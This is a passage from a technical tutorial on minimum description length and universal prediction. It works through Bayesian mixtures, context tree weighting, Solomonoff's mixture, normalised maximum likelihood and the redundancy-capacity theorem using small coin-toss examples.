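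The Laplace rule encodes ten *a*'s in 3.459 bits and the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule in 2.505. These are also their largest regrets on texts of ten tokens. Koolen's general formulas give a worst-case regret, in bits, of log₂(n + 1) for the Laplace rule and at most ½ log₂ n + 1 for the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule. The Laplace rule does worse at the extremes because only coins within about 1/n of θ = 1 give a long run of *a*'s a high probability, and the uniform prior gives those coins a total weight of only about 1/n.

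### The marginal likelihood is a forecasting record

Statisticians call p_w(x) the marginal likelihood of the class. Its definition refers to the whole text and all parameter values, which makes it look like a measure of average fit. But the mixture is a distribution over texts, so the chain rule applies to it:

−log₂ p_w(x₁…xₙ) = Σₜ −log₂ p_w(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁).

The marginal likelihood, written as a code length, is therefore the mixture's total log loss in forecasting, as the totals in the table illustrate.

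Bayesian statisticians compare two model classes by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, the Bayes factor. Its base-2 logarithm is the difference between the two total losses, so the Bayes factor favours the class whose mixture has forecast the text better. Grünwald and Roos liken this view of model selection to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training, except that here each item is forecast before it is seen and then used to forecast the next one. They credit the view to Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid, who both published it in 1984.

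This explains how a Bayes factor can penalise a large class without an explicit penalty. On the text with seven *a*'s, the class containing only the fair coin needs 10 bits. The best biased coin needs 8.813 bits, but it can't be identified before the text is seen. The Laplace mixture has to estimate the bias from the counts as they build up, so it needs 1.553 bits more than the best coin, or 10.366 in total. The Bayes factor therefore favours the fair coin by 1.29 to 1. On ten *a*'s, it favours the class of biased coins by 93 to 1.

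With the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform one, the second ratio is 180 to 1. Bayes factors depend on the prior because the prior affects the mixture's early forecasts. A class that contains good predictors can still lose on a short text if its prior gives them little weight. A low marginal likelihood is therefore evidence against the combination of class and prior.

### What the prior means

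MDL and subjective Bayesian statistics use the same formulas here but interpret the weights differently. For a subjective Bayesian, w(θ) expresses how strongly someone believes in θ before seeing the data, and a good prior matches those beliefs. In MDL, the prior only serves to build a code, as with two-part codes. Large weights mark the members for which the code will be short from the start, and the usual measure of quality is regret. The Jeffreys prior is better than the uniform prior for ten coin tosses by this measure because its worst-case regret is lower, whether or not anyone believes that extreme coins are common.

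Grünwald and Roos give an example in which the two readings differ. A statistician who has many variables that might help predict an outcome may put large prior weights on models that use only a few of them, perhaps because a small model may already predict well on limited data. The same statistician may be almost certain that a larger model will predict better once more data arrive. If the weights expressed beliefs, they would be inconsistent with this expectation, because a large weight would mean that the small model is probably true, or at least that acting as if it were true is the best way to predict.

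The two readings also differ when every model in the class is wrong. A subjective Bayesian who knows this cannot honestly distribute probability 1 among the models, but the regret bound still holds because its proof does not assume a true source. In the foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), Rissanen describes the view that statistics should seek a good explanation of the data, and not the mechanism that generated them, as "drastically different". Grünwald applies the same reasoning to Occam's razor. He argues that preferring simple models when data are scarce is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. This is his reply to critics who object that the world is complex, so simple models are not especially likely to be true.

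The disagreement is narrower than these statements suggest. MDL researchers still check whether a method would find the right member of the class if that member had generated the data, and they distrust a method that would not. They use this as a sanity check, whereas in much of traditional statistics it is the basis for designing the method. If all members are wrong, a small regret does not guarantee good predictions, because the best member may predict badly, and the posterior can behave in unexpected ways.

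### Context trees

Coin models ignore the order of tokens, so they are poor models of text. A Markov model of order k predicts the next token from the last k tokens, called the context. With two possible tokens, *a* and *b*, there are 2ᵏ contexts with one parameter each. A mixture over these models can be computed by applying the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule separately in each context, using counts of the tokens that have followed that context. Its regret grows as 2ᵏ⁻¹ log₂ n, or ½ log₂ n per parameter.

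For larger alphabets the number of parameters becomes unmanageable. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives it as mᵏ(m − 1) for m different tokens and a context of k tokens. With the 256 possible values of a byte and a context of three bytes, that is about 4.3 billion parameters, and most contexts never occur in a text of ordinary length. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule also learns more slowly when m is large. It gives token z a probability of (n_z + ½)/(n + m/2), where n_z counts the times z has followed the context and n counts the times any token has. If the same byte has followed a context ten times out of ten, the rule gives it a probability of only 10.5/138, or 7.6%.

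Many of a full Markov model's parameters are unnecessary if some contexts need less memory than others. In English, the letter *q* almost determines the next letter, whatever came before it. A context tree represents such differences. Its root stands for the empty context, each branch extends the context one token further into the past, and each leaf has its own next-token distribution. A tree for the tokens *a* and *b* might have one leaf for all contexts ending in *a*, but separate leaves for those ending in *ab* and *bb*. Kontoyiannis and colleagues describe a chain with three possible tokens and a memory of up to five tokens. It needs 26 parameters as a tree and 486 as a full Markov model.

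The right tree is unknown, so a mixture should average over trees as well as parameters. The number of binary trees grows rapidly with the maximum depth D. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) count 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for D = 1 to 5 in *Context Tree Switching*. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the average exactly without listing every tree.

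For each context s, let P_KT(s) be the Krichevsky-Trofimov probability of the tokens that followed s in the text. Writing *a*s and *b*s for the context s extended one token further into the past, the algorithm computes

P_w(s) = P_KT(s) if s has length D,

P_w(s) = ½ · P_KT(s) + ½ · P_w(*a*s) · P_w(*b*s) if s is shorter.

The first term in the second line covers the trees in which s is a leaf, and the second covers those that branch at s. The second term is a product because branching divides the tokens that followed s into two groups, and a separate subtree predicts each group. Multiplying out the brackets from the root down produces one term for every tree. Each term is the tree's marginal likelihood times a weight of 2^(−c), where c is the number of nodes in the tree above depth D, so larger trees tend to get smaller weights. Kontoyiannis and colleagues prove that, for alphabets of any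 size, the value at the root is the exact mixture.

With D = 1 there are only two trees. One ignores the past, and the other has a separate distribution after each token. For the code lengths below, we assume that the sender and receiver know a *b* comes just before the text.

| Text | No memory, bits | One token of memory, bits | Context tree weighting, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaaabaab | 10.840 | 10.356 | 10.578 |
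| aaaaaaaaaa | 2.505 | 3.431 | 2.895 |
| ababababab | 12.023 | 4.045 | 5.040 |

The mixture is never more than one bit behind the better tree, as the regret bound requires. On *ababababab* it is almost a full bit behind, because the tree without memory gives the text a probability 252 times smaller and so adds almost nothing to the average.

A new token affects only the contexts that match the tokens just before it, one for each length from 0 to D. The algorithm updates the counts and probabilities at those D + 1 nodes, so processing n tokens takes a number of steps proportional to nD. Kontoyiannis and colleagues ran their algorithms with memory lengths up to 1,500 on a recording of about four million samples of neural activity. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) still uses context tree weighting with Krichevsky-Trofimov leaves as part of a new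 statistical method.

The regret bound for context tree weighting is the sum of c bits for the tree and, if the text is long enough, at most ½ log₂(n/ℓ) + 1 bits for each of its ℓ leaves. For the tree above with leaves *a*, *ab* and *bb*, a maximum depth of 3 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the structure adds 5 bits and the three leaves add 15.6. The mixture therefore uses at most 20.6 bits more than this tree with its best parameters. For the full tree of depth 3, which has eight leaves, the bound is 42.9 bits. The same algorithm satisfies both bounds on every text, so nobody has to decide in advance how much context to use.

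All these guarantees compare the mixture with the best single member for the whole text. If a file begins as English prose and continues as computer code, the best single member may be a poor compromise. Veness and colleagues instead average over sequences of models, which can change model at any token. For N models and a text of n tokens, the resulting code is at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits longer than that of any sequence with m switches. With two models, one switch and 1,000 tokens, that is 22 bits. If no switch is needed, the bound is still 11 bits, compared with 1 bit for the ordinary mixture. Veness and colleagues also used switching inside the context tree, which gave consistently shorter codes than context tree weighting on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files for testing compressors.

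### Averaging over all programs

Context trees are still a restricted class. Text in which every hundredth token is *b* has an obvious pattern that a tree of depth 5 cannot represent. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to remove the restriction by averaging over all computer programs. His mixture gives a text x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over programs p whose output begins with x, and a program's length counts only the bits that the machine reads before it has printed x. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives an equivalent definition: feed fair coin tosses to a universal computer as its program, and M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x.

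The coin-toss definition makes the regret bound almost immediate. Suppose some program of K bits turns random input into texts with distribution μ. The first K tosses spell out this program with probability 2^(−K), and the remaining tosses then supply its random input. Hence M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · μ(x), or in bits,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

If a source takes 1,000 bits to program, the mixture's total loss exceeds the source's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the text. No one has to guess in advance whether the source is a coin, a context tree or something more elaborate. If a computable source generates the text, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states a stronger result, that M's forecasts for the whole future come to agree with the source's.

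*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that Solomonoff's mixture essentially solves the philosophical problem of induction. One of its test cases is the confirmation problem, which the Laplace rule illustrates. After ten *a*'s, the rule gives a probability of 11/1011, about 1%, to another thousand *a*'s. However many *a*'s have occurred, it gives probability zero to the hypothesis that all future tokens will be *a*, because its uniform prior gives no weight to the single coin θ = 1. Solomonoff's mixture includes a short program that prints *a* forever, and the weight of that program grows as the *a*'s accumulate.

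M is so general that no algorithm can compute it. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces the difficulty to programs that never halt. A program that has printed nothing for a year might still print x, and no general procedure can tell whether it will. Programs that stop printing also make the probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to less than 1.

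The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. As with Kolmogorov complexity, changing the computer changes the regret bound only by a constant, but that constant can exceed the length of any available text. The usual replies are that the mixtures for different computers converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations can replace M. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge. A predictor that someone can run may therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, even after unlimited data.

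## Normalised maximum likelihood: the smallest worst-case regret

The regret of a Bayesian mixture varies from text to text. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 2.027 bits on ten tokens with seven *a*'s and 2.505 bits on ten *a*'s. Another prior would change these figures, but trying priors one by one would never show how low the worst-case regret can go. The distribution with the smallest possible worst-case regret is normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which we can compute by hand for small classes.

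### The game

A predictor first chooses a distribution q over all texts of n tokens. An adversary who knows q then picks a text x, and the predictor incurs the regret of q on x. The predictor's goal is to choose the q that minimises the largest regret over all texts.

Although real predictors work token by token, the adversary gains nothing by waiting for each forecast before choosing the next token. A next-token forecaster is equivalent to a distribution over whole texts, and an adversary who knows that distribution can work out all the forecasts in advance. Koolen uses this equivalence to replace a game of n alternating moves with a single choice of the distribution q followed by a single choice of text.

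### Shtarkov's theorem

Yuri Shtarkov, later one of the inventors of context tree weighting, solved the game in 1987. Let m(x) be the best likelihood of x in the class, that is, the maximum of p_θ(x) over θ. Adding up m(x) over all texts of length n gives the Shtarkov sum C. If C is finite, the solution is

p_NML(x) = m(x) / C.

Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) give essentially this proof in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*. The regret of NML on x is log₂ [m(x) / p_NML(x)] = log₂ C, which is the same for every text. Any other distribution q also has probabilities that add up to 1, so some text x must have q(x) < p_NML(x). On that text the regret of q is log₂ [m(x) / q(x)], which is more than log₂ C, so q has a larger worst-case regret than NML.

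For biased coins and texts of two tokens, the best likelihoods of the four possible texts are 1, ¼, ¼ and 1. Their sum is C = 2.5, so the regret is log₂ 2.5 = 1.322 bits.

| Text | Best likelihood | NML probability | Best code length in hindsight | NML code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.322 |
| ab | ¼ | 0.1 | 2 | 3.322 |
| ba | ¼ | 0.1 | 2 | 3.322 |
| bb | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.322 |

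The hindsight code lengths violate the Kraft inequality, so NML adds the same constant to each to make them satisfy it. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024) defines the complexity of a class as the smallest constant that suffices.

For three tokens, *aaa* and *bbb* have best likelihood 1 and each of the other six texts has 4/27, so C = 2 + 6 × 4/27 = 2.889. For ten tokens, C = 4.660, and the regret is log₂ C = 2.220 bits on each of the 1,024 texts. The text with seven *a*'s takes 8.813 + 2.220 = 11.033 bits, and the text with ten *a*'s takes 2.220 bits. The table compares this code with the earlier ones.

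| Code | Seven a's | Ten a's | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin only | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| Two-part code, eleven coins | 12.272 | 3.459 | 3.459 |
| Two-part code, four coins | 10.894 | 2.740 | 2.782 |
| Mixture of eleven coins | 10.502 | 2.883 | 2.883 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 10.366 | 3.459 | 3.459 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys prior | 10.840 | 2.505 | 2.505 |
| NML | 11.033 | 2.220 | 2.220 |

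NML has the smallest worst-case regret, but it doesn't give the shortest code for every text. For seven *a*'s, only the eleven-coin two-part code is longer than the NML code. The mixtures give shorter codes there because their regret is larger on extreme texts.

On the text with seven *a*'s, all six codes for biased coins take more than the fair coin's 10 bits, so MDL selects the fair coin even though the coin with θ = 0.7 fits better. With eight *a*'s, the NML code length falls to 9.439 bits and MDL selects the class of biased coins. If the coin is fair, NML wrongly selects the larger class whenever eight or more of the ten tokens are the same, which happens in 10.9% of cases. In most of these mistakes, the two code lengths differ only slightly. The difference reaches 7.78 bits with ten *a*'s, but a fair coin gives a result that extreme with a probability of only 2 in 1,024.

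### Counting distinguishable distributions

The Shtarkov sum has a second reading, which comes from sorting the texts by their best-fitting member. All texts with seven *a*'s have the same best coin, θ = 0.7. Together they contribute the probability that this coin produces exactly seven *a*'s, which is 0.267. In general,

C = Σ_θ (probability that a text drawn from p_θ has θ as its best fit),

where the sum runs over the members that are the best fit for some text. A member contributes 1 if its texts always identify it, and less if they often look like the work of another member. The always-*a* coin contributes 1, because its only text fits no other coin as well. The fair coin contributes only 0.246, because it usually gives some number of *a*'s other than five. Eleven coins can be the best fit to ten tokens, but together they count as only 4.66 distinguishable ones. Koolen describes the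 sum as the number of parameters that are "essentially different" at a given text length.

C is exactly 2 for a class containing only the always-*a* and always-*b* coins. For a class containing only the coins with θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6, C is 1.256 for ten tokens, which are rarely enough to tell the coins apart, and about 1.999 for 1,000 tokens. C can never exceed M for a class of M members, so NML is at least as good in the worst case as an equally weighted mixture, whose regret can reach log₂ M. For the class of all coins, C keeps growing with the length of the text and reaches about 40 at 1,000 tokens, which makes the regret 5.33 bits.

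Classes with the same number of parameters can also differ in complexity. The class of coins with θ between 0.4 and 0.6 has one parameter, like the class of all coins, but for ten tokens its Shtarkov sum is 1.512 and its regret only 0.597 bits. It encodes the text with seven *a*'s in 9.721 bits, compared with 10 bits for the fair coin. The evidence for a bias was therefore too weak to offset the regret of the class of all coins, but strong enough to offset that of the narrower class. As with any code, the predictor has to fix the range before seeing the text.

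Sorting also makes the sum easier to compute by reducing 1,024 terms to eleven. With continuous data, the sum becomes an integral over all possible datasets, which has 200 dimensions for 100 observations of two numbers each. *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (2026) reports that researchers historically avoided computing this integral directly. Suzuki and colleagues proved that the same shortcut, integrating over best-fitting parameters instead of datasets, is correct for continuous data. They note that researchers had long used it without a proof.

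### The answer depends on where the text ends

NML distributes probability over texts of one fixed length, called the horizon, and changing the horizon changes the predictions. Grünwald and Roos show this with a small example. With a horizon of two tokens, *aa* has probability 0.4. With a horizon of three, *aa* is the beginning of *aaa* and *aab*, whose probabilities add up to (1 + 4/27) / 2.889 = 0.397. The probability of a second *a* after the first is therefore 0.8 with a horizon of two and 0.795 with a horizon of three.

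The difference is small, but it makes NML a separate predictor for each text length. A Bayesian mixture with a fixed prior gives the same forecast however much text is still to come. Someone encoding a document as it is written cannot use NML without knowing the document's final length.

In *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014) prove that NML can be written exactly as a weighted sum of members of the class. The result holds whenever a statistic with finitely many values, such as the number of *a*'s, contains all the information a text gives about which member generated it. For two tokens, the weights are 0.3 on the always-*a* coin, 0.4 on the fair coin and 0.3 on the always-*b* coin. For three tokens, they are 0.295, 0.410 and 0.295. NML for coins depends on the horizon because it is a Bayesian mixture whose prior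 changes with the number of tokens.

In other classes some of the weights must be negative, so no ordinary prior reproduces NML. In one of the paper's examples, there is a single observation with three possible values and three candidate distributions, and the only solution gives the distributions weights −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. The resulting probabilities are still positive. Even with negative weights, the representation is useful for computation. Calculating a next-token probability directly requires summing over all continuations, up to Vⁿ⁻¹ for a vocabulary of V tokens, whereas the weighted sum for coins has only n + 1 terms.

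Horizon dependence is almost unavoidable. *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) shows this for one-parameter exponential families, a large group of standard distributions that includes the coin-flip, normal and Poisson distributions. Only three of these families, up to a change of variable, have an optimal strategy that does not depend on the horizon. In all three the Shtarkov sum is infinite, so the strategy is optimal only once some initial data are given. Ordinary NML therefore depends on the horizon wherever it exists in this group.

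### Infinite sums and luckiness functions

With a finite vocabulary and a fixed length, the Shtarkov sum is always finite, because there are finitely many texts and each contributes at most 1. With infinitely many possible texts, the sum can be infinite. Suppose someone tosses a coin that lands on *a* with probability θ and otherwise on *b*, stopping at the first *b*. The possible texts are *b*, *ab*, *aab* and so on, and a text with k *a*'s has probability θᵏ(1 − θ). Choosing the best θ for each text gives likelihoods of 1, 0.25, 0.148 and 0.105 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. For large k they shrink roughly as 1/(2.718k), too slowly for their sum to converge. No predictor can therefore keep its regret below a finite bound on every text, and NML does not exist. Grünwald and Roos note that the same happens in almost every standard class for unbounded data, even normal distributions with a known variance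 and an unknown mean.

One repair is to restrict θ, for example to values below 0.99, but the choice of boundary is arbitrary. Grünwald and Roos prefer a luckiness function v(θ), a non-negative weight that states in advance for which data the predictor accepts more regret. The definition becomes

p(x) = max over θ of [p_θ(x) · v(θ)] / C_v,

where C_v is the sum of the numerators over all texts. The proof of Shtarkov's theorem carries over word for word if m(x) includes the weight. If v is constant, the result is ordinary NML.

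In the coin-tossing example, v(θ) = 1 − θ is enough. The weighted likelihoods shrink as 1/k² and C_v is 1.366, so every text takes 0.45 bits more than its best weighted code length. Compared with the best coin without the weight, the regret now depends on the text:

| Text | Regret, bits |
|---|---|
| b | 0.45 |
| ab | 1.20 |
| ten a's, then b | 3.42 |
| 1,000 a's, then b | 9.86 |

The predictor does best when the run of *a*'s is short, but it still does reasonably well on a long run because its regret grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

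A luckiness function v looks like a prior, but it need not sum or integrate to 1. It also covers methods that seemed separate, such as two-part codes, which correspond to a v that is positive only on a grid of parameters. For the eleven-coin grid, the shortest codewords used 4.660 / 11 = 0.424 of the total that the Kraft inequality allows, and dividing by this figure turns the two-part code into ordinary NML. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights in a regression corresponds to a v that falls exponentially with that sum. Grünwald and Roos recommend a constant v, which treats all members alike, where the normalising sum is finite and nobody has a reason to favour particular data.

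If the sum is infinite, their default is to let the first few observations determine v. The function v(θ) is then the probability that θ gives to the first m observations, and the predictor applies NML to the rest. This is conditional NML, which minimises the worst-case regret on the remaining data given that beginning. For example, v(θ) = 1 − θ is the probability of the text *b*, so the figures in the table are what a predictor would get after one earlier round that ended immediately. After an earlier round with a long run of *a*'s, the predictor would be lucky with other long runs.

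### When the class can fit any text

NML fails differently when the model class is so flexible that it contains a near-perfect fit for every text. The maximum likelihood of each text is then close to 1. There are Vⁿ texts of n tokens over a vocabulary of size V, so the Shtarkov sum approaches Vⁿ and NML approaches the uniform distribution. In the limit, it gives every next token probability 1/V, whatever came before, and its regret is n log₂ V bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 15.6 bits per token, the same as listing the tokens without compression.

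NML still has the smallest worst-case regret in this case, but the guarantee is not useful. For any text, the best member of the class needs almost no bits, so the guarantee is only that the predictor uses at most as many bits as the raw text. If the adversary chooses random tokens, no predictor can do well on them, but the member chosen in hindsight has memorised them and predicts them almost perfectly.

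A network architecture with all possible settings of its weights is such a class for texts short enough to memorise. The guarantee regains some use for much longer texts. A billion weights of 16 bits each allow at most 2^(16 billion) different networks, so the regret cannot exceed 16 billion bits, however long the text is. Raw text at 15.6 bits per token reaches that size after about a billion tokens, so the bound guarantees compression only for texts longer than that.

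NML is also infeasible to compute for such a class, because the Shtarkov sum requires finding the best weights for every possible text, and there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. A restrictive luckiness function can make the guarantee meaningful again by favouring some networks over others, but the computation remains infeasible. Feasible codes for networks, such as the prequential codes discussed later, do not achieve exact minimax regret.

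### Looking one token ahead

Sequential NML avoids both the horizon and the sum over futures by treating every token as if it were the last. To predict the next token, it appends each candidate z to the text so far, y, and finds the best likelihood of the extended text:

p(z | y) = m(yz) / Σ m(yz′), where the sum runs over all candidates z′.

For coins, the probability of another *a* is 0.8 after one *a*, 0.871 after two and 0.963 after nine. On ten *a*'s, the total is 2.138 bits, slightly less than with NML. Shtarkov's theorem implies that the regret on some other text must then be higher than NML's. The regret is greatest, at 2.360 bits, on texts that keep the two counts as equal as possible throughout, such as *ababababab*. The worst-case regret is 2.220 bits for NML and 2.505 bits for the Jeffreys mixture.

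The order of the tokens now affects the code length, although it does not affect the probability that any coin in the class assigns to the text. The text *aabaaabaab* takes 11.119 bits, and *aaaaaaabbb*, with the same counts, takes 10.984. Bartlett and colleagues report that looking only one step ahead adds at most a constant number of bits for exponential families in general. Sequential NML is exactly optimal, given initial data, only in the three families whose optimal predictions do not depend on the horizon, and in those families the order of the tokens does not change the total.

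### Predictive NML and neural networks

Researchers have adapted the one-step idea to the usual machine learning setting, where there is a training set and one new case to predict. For each possible label, predictive NML adds the new case to the training set with that label, retrains the model, and records the probability that the retrained model gives to the label. It then divides these probabilities by their sum, S. Sequential NML scores the likelihood of all the data, whereas predictive NML scores only the new item. Some papers, including one of those below, call the predictive version conditional NML.

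In the coin example, after nine *a*'s, retraining with a tenth *a* gives θ = 1, so *a* gets probability 1. Retraining with a *b* instead gives θ = 0.9, so *b* gets probability 0.1. Dividing by the sum, S = 1.1, gives 0.909 for *a*, and the same calculation for any counts gives the Laplace rule. The regret for this one prediction, against a model trained with the correct label, is log₂ S = 0.138 bits. It can be computed before the label is known, so a large value can serve as a warning that the training data would have been compatible with several different answers.

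In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) tried this on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the network once and then, for each test image and each of the ten labels, fine-tuned its last layers for ten passes through the data. Accuracy hardly changed, from 91.83% to 91.84%, but the mean log loss fell by 14% and its standard deviation by 62%, because the method avoided the most confident mistakes. For the roughly 70% of images with the lowest regret, 99% of predictions were correct.

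They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels until they fitted the training set perfectly. Average regret rose from 0.49 with correct labels to 0.89 with random ones, on a base-10 logarithmic scale where 1 means that the network can fit each of the ten labels with certainty. The higher regret was thus a sign that the network had learned nothing general. These figures come from a few rounds of fine-tuning from one starting point, not from the best weights in the whole class. A network this flexible could have fitted any label to any image if fully retrained, which would have made the regret uninformative.

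Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, demonstrate that danger on a much simpler model, logistic regression on points in a plane. The method gives both classes nearly equal probability almost everywhere away from the training data, even where extrapolation would be reasonable. A penalty on the weights, which acts as a luckiness function, makes the predictions less cautious. Retraining on all the data for every query can take hours, so Zhou and Levine summarise the training set by an approximate Gaussian distribution over the weights. Each candidate label then requires fitting only one new example. They prove that this approximation becomes accurate for large training sets if the loss is smooth and convex, conditions that deep networks do not meet. In their experiments, the method compared well with others on unfamiliar inputs, but it still needs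 a separate optimisation for each label, so a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary would need 50,000 optimisations for every token of text.

A cheaper version leaves the network fixed and updates only its last layer. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) introduced it as a way to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes it among the detectors it compares. The regret has a closed form,

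log Σₖ pₖ / (pₖ + pₖᵘ(1 − pₖ)),

where pₖ is the network's ordinary probability for label k and u, between 0 and 1, measures how far the input's features lie outside the directions common in training. If u = 0, the sum is 1 and the regret is zero. If u = 1 and the network is almost certain of one label out of ten, the sum is about 5.5 and the regret 2.46 bits. The score can therefore flag a prediction as unreliable even when the network itself assigns it a probability close to 1.

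The theory behind predictive NML is weaker than these uses suggest. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, give a simple class on which it never learns. Each member assigns label 1 to a single input and label 0 to all others. Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 different inputs, all labelled 0, and now receives a new one. Some member fits all the data perfectly with either label, because the input labelled 1 could be this one or one not yet seen. Predictive NML therefore gives each label probability ½, and would do the same after a million zeros. Sequential NML fails in the same way.

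Full NML does not have this problem if the 1,000 inputs are known in advance. Only 1,001 label sequences are possible, all zeros or a single 1 somewhere, so its total regret is log₂ 1001, or about 10 bits. The one-step methods lose a bit on each zero, up to 1,000 bits, because their predictions depend on whether a label is possible, not on how many of the possible sequences contain it. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) extends the exact theory to inputs that arrive one at a time and may depend on earlier labels. The minimax regret then depends on the largest Shtarkov sum over all the ways of choosing the inputs as the labels arrive.

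Fogel and Feder propose judging a learner by its average loss when it predicts each item from all the others. Under this criterion, the regret per item for the class with one special value shrinks towards zero roughly as log N / N for N items. They prove a bound of the same form for a much wider range of classes, including every class of yes-or-no rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class can produce.

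## When the Bayesian and minimax answers coincide

NML is defined without a prior, but for coins it is a Bayesian mixture. Minimax prediction and mixtures are more closely connected when the opponent chooses a source instead of a text. The source then generates the tokens at random, and the predictor is compared with the source itself, not with the best fit in hindsight. The *worst-case redundancy* of a predictor q is the maximum of D(p_θ‖q) over all sources θ in the class. The predictor that minimises it is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, whose prior we can characterise exactly.

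### The redundancy-capacity theorem

A model class can be treated as a noisy communication channel. A sender picks θ with probability w(θ), and a receiver sees a text drawn from p_θ. The mutual information I_w is the expected number of bits that the text reveals about θ. Its largest value over all priors w is the channel's capacity, which in Shannon's theory is the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages reliably. Barron, Rissanen and Yu credit the link between redundancy and capacity to the information theorist Lee Davisson. The theorem states that

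min over q of max over θ of D(p_θ‖q) = max over w of I_w.

If some prior w₀ attains the maximum on the right, the mixture under w₀ is the optimal predictor. Statisticians call w₀ the least favourable prior because it maximises the smallest average redundancy that a predictor can achieve.

Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, prove a more general version, and the same argument works here. It starts from an identity that holds for every prior and every predictor:

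Σ_θ w(θ) · D(p_θ‖q) = I_w + D(p_w‖q).

The left side is the average redundancy of q. The last term is never negative, so this average is at least I_w. Every predictor's worst-case redundancy is at least as large as its average redundancy, so it is at least I_w for every w, and therefore at least the capacity.

It remains to show that the mixture under w₀ achieves this. Suppose its redundancy exceeded the capacity for some source θ. Shifting a little weight from w₀ to θ would then change the mutual information at an initial rate of D(p_θ‖p_w₀) minus the capacity. This rate is positive, so the mutual information would rise above its maximum, which is impossible. So the redundancy is at most the capacity for every source. Its average under w₀ equals the capacity, so it must equal the capacity for every source with positive weight.

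### Two sources and one token

Suppose source 1 always emits *a*, source 2 emits *a* or *b* with equal probability, and the text is a single token. If the predictor gives *a* probability s, its redundancy is −log₂ s under source 1 and ½ log₂(½ / s) + ½ log₂(½ / (1 − s)) under source 2. Raising s above ½ reduces the redundancy under source 1 and increases it under source 2, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, which is when s = 4(1 − s), or s = 4/5. A mixture with weight w on source 2 gives *b* probability w/2, so the least favourable prior puts weight 2/5 on source 2. The redundancy is then log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.322 bits under either source.

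The capacity calculation gives the same number. Under this prior, the token has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The coin toss inside source 2 accounts for 0.4 bits on average, and the remaining 0.322 bits are information about the source.

The best likelihoods are 1 for *a* and ½ for *b*, which sum to 1.5. NML therefore assigns them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and its regret is log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits on either token. A mixture with weight 2/3 on source 2 gives the same probabilities.

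| Predictor | Weight on source 2 | Redundancy, source 1 | Redundancy, source 2 | Regret on *a* | Regret on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy optimum | 2/5 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 1.322 |
| Equal weights | 1/2 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 1.000 |
| NML | 2/3 | 0.585 | 0.085 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

Under source 2, the redundancy optimum loses 1.322 bits when *b* occurs but gains 0.678 bits on the source when *a* occurs. That gain does not count towards regret, because after an *a* the benchmark is source 1. Barron, Rissanen and Yu also study expected regret, which averages over texts from a source but keeps the best fit in hindsight as the benchmark. They show that the minimax solution is the mixture with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from NML. In this example NML is itself a mixture, so it is the solution, and the minimax expected regret is again 0.585 bits. Minimax redundancy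 is lower here because of the different benchmark, not the averaging.

The gap between minimax redundancy and minimax regret narrows with more tokens. Ten tokens from source 2 almost always include a *b*, which reveals the source. At that length, the minimax redundancy is 0.994 bits and the minimax regret is 0.999 bits, both close to the one bit needed to identify one of two sources.

For the class of all coins, minimising worst-case redundancy and minimising worst-case regret give different mixtures. With two tokens, the least favourable prior puts weight 0.441 on each of the two deterministic coins and 0.118 on the fair coin, and the resulting mixture has a worst-case redundancy of 1.087 bits. NML puts weight 0.3 on each deterministic coin and 0.4 on the fair coin, and its regret is 1.322 bits. The first mixture gives the text *ab* a probability of only 0.029, compared with 0.1 under NML.

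### Term by term in large samples

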